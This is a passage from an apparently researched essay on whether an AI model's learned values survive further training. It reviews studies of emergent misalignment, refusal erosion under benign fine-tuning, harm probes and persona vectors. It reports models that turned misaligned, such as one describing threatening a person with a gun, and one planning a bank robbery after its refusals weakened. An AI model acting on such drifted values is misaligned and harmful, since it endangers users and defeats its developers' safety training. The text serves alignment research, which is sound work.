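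Optimists can also argue that values and capabilities change together because they draw on the same concepts. If a model's refusals depend on the same representation of harm that it uses to predict text about crimes and injuries, then better training on text should improve both the refusals and the predictions. This is a good reason to expect a value to stay attached to its concept, but what the concept covers can still change. In the earlier example, a rule to leave the fish alone would stay attached to the concept of a fish, but it would stop protecting whales once the model sorted animals by descent. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the developers meant to protect.

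Human feedback could correct the rule if it continues throughout training and someone checks how the model treats whales. Suddenness matters more here than in the other arguments, because correction takes time and the model could act on its changed concept in the meantime. Byrnes agrees that people are closely involved in how AI is used today, but he doesn't expect this to last.

### Abrupt changes in conduct

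Fine-tuning experiments show how further training affects a model's learned values. The most abrupt changes occur in emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned well-behaved models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

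*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models by comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. One was DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it, the copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

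In one run of that model, the two copies behaved about equally well until step 8 of 40, and then the one trained on insecure code got sharply worse. By step 8, that copy had learned 93% of the coding task. Across all seven runs with emergent misalignment, the copies trained on insecure code had also learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before a statistically significant difference appeared. This test makes the onset look somewhat later than it is, because a small difference may not reach significance.

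Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from the one whose group measured singular values) examined how the loss changes as misalignment emerges in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. Each halving of the loss then brings the same increase in misalignment, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 nats would matter as much as one from 1 to 0.5, though it would hardly show on a graph. This may be why misalignment can keep growing after a model seems to have finished learning its task. The loss was still informative, since the researchers tried several learning schedules and found none that gave much better behaviour at the same or a lower loss. But this is the loss on a narrow dataset, and we can infer little from it about the loss on general text.

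It is less clear that anything inside the model changes abruptly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. To detect sudden turns in its path, they calculated

c(t) = cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t)),

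where v(t) stands for a vector of the adapter's weights at step t. The result is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. It spiked at about step 200 in the first phase, in line with earlier reports of a sudden turn, but not in the later phases. Across training, such turns did not consistently match the model's misaligned behaviour.

Rao and colleagues also found that the behaviour itself was fragile. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to restore the model's good behaviour and protect it against the next round of bad advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

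Even a real collapse in a model's behavior can happen smoothly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that alignment loss in fine-tuning at first grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. On a fourth-power curve, only 6% of the final damage has occurred halfway through training, and 41% four fifths of the way through. An observer who checked only occasionally could easily mistake this for a jump.

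Whether values are stranded depends mostly on what the fine-tuning changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives evidence that the fine-tuning mainly draws on something the model already has. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Only the instruction varied, so the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in similar directions.

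When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The model therefore didn't need a new concept to become misaligned. Its disposition seems to have changed while its existing concepts stayed largely in place. But the evidence comes from a single model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked more than the persona.

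*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters, which would be a change in its concepts as well as its behaviour. The evidence includes questionnaires that models answered while playing various roles. Because these answers are behaviour, they can't show directly whether the underlying representations have changed.

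### Testing old probes on newer checkpoints

A more direct way to test whether a concept has survived is to locate it in a model, train the model further and look in the same place. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, did this with the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They fitted linear probes to eight chat models, fine-tuned the models on ordinary data such as general instructions and mathematics problems, and applied the old probes unchanged to the 138 resulting versions. An old probe works only if the distinction is still readable in the original way, whereas a new probe could find it even if it had moved.

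Training on ordinary data often weakened refusals. Llama-3.1-8B at first declined to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 examples of general instructions, it began to plan the robbery. The rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

Yet at the last token of the request, the old probes worked in every version. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, they scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

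The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer began. Cao and colleagues measured the probe's separation of harmful and harmless requests as the difference between their average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Where refusals had weakened, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% where they had held up. The probe still ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, but at its old threshold it missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests.

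Harmful and harmless requests can remain easy to tell apart even when many harmful ones fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose harmless requests score about 0 and harmful ones about 10, with a spread of 1 and a threshold of 5. If the harmful average falls to 5.3 and the spread grows to 1.3, the two groups still hardly overlap, but about four in ten harmful requests now fall below the threshold.

In these models, the concept of harm seems to have survived while its connection to refusal weakened. The internal change came early. After 25 of 200 training steps, the separation just before the answer had already fallen by about half, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

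Cao and colleagues note that a probe shows what information a model's activations carry, but not whether the model uses it. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from everyday instructions, so most were probably clear cases. A model could therefore change which difficult requests it classifies as harmful without much effect on the results.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a concept unrelated to values. Probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models and their finished versions with little loss when applied at the positions of the text itself. The main changes came at the positions after the text, where the model prepares its answer.

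The internal directions that produce refusals are less stable. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during instruction training and found that it kept drifting gradually, most of all early on. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), many refusal directions found at different stages of training still worked at the end. In each of three models, four to six of these directions pushed compliance with harmless prompts below 80% when added individually to the activations. But those models had gone through the paper's own safety training, so ordinary training may preserve fewer.

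All of this further training is short compared with pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four character traits through most of the training of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, they had the model write as a character with a trait, such as evil, and as one without it. The difference between the model's average activations in the two cases is called a persona vector, and adding it to the model's activations should strengthen the trait.

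The vectors could be found after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early versions still made the finished chat model more evil or more sycophantic. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, but two unrelated directions among thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero. The vectors changed most at the start and then gradually settled. What they captured also changed a little, as sadism became more common in the text the model wrote for evil characters.

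The results were less reassuring for Apertus, another open model, with 8 billion parameters. Vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model, while early vectors for rudeness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Training on conduct may have made the chat model resist evil in general, but that wouldn't explain why later evil vectors worked better. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a value-related direction failed to transfer. It doesn't show that the model came to count different things as evil, or that the change was sudden.

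A transfer can also fail because of the probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes from early checkpoints to predict how well later checkpoints would do on benchmarks. One kind of probe kept an accuracy of about 0.75 (guessing scores 0.5) up to the final checkpoint. Another kind dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints of the same model.

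### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have found a language model reorganising a concept and leaving behind a value it had learned. The existing experiments were unlikely to find such a case. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed concepts through a long period of training, but most of it came before developers had trained the model how to behave, so it had few learned values to leave behind. Cao and colleagues started with models that had learned to refuse harmful requests, but trained them for only 200 steps, on data that gave them little reason to change their concept of harm.

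In a better test, researchers would teach a value to an early checkpoint and then continue with a large amount of general training. They would repeatedly measure the loss and the relevant features, and test the model on borderline cases where the old and new concepts would lead to different answers. They would also need a comparison model that had not learned the value, to see whether its concept changed in the same way. If the behaviour on borderline cases shifted at the same time as the features, while the loss stayed smooth, that would be the first good evidence of a stranded value.
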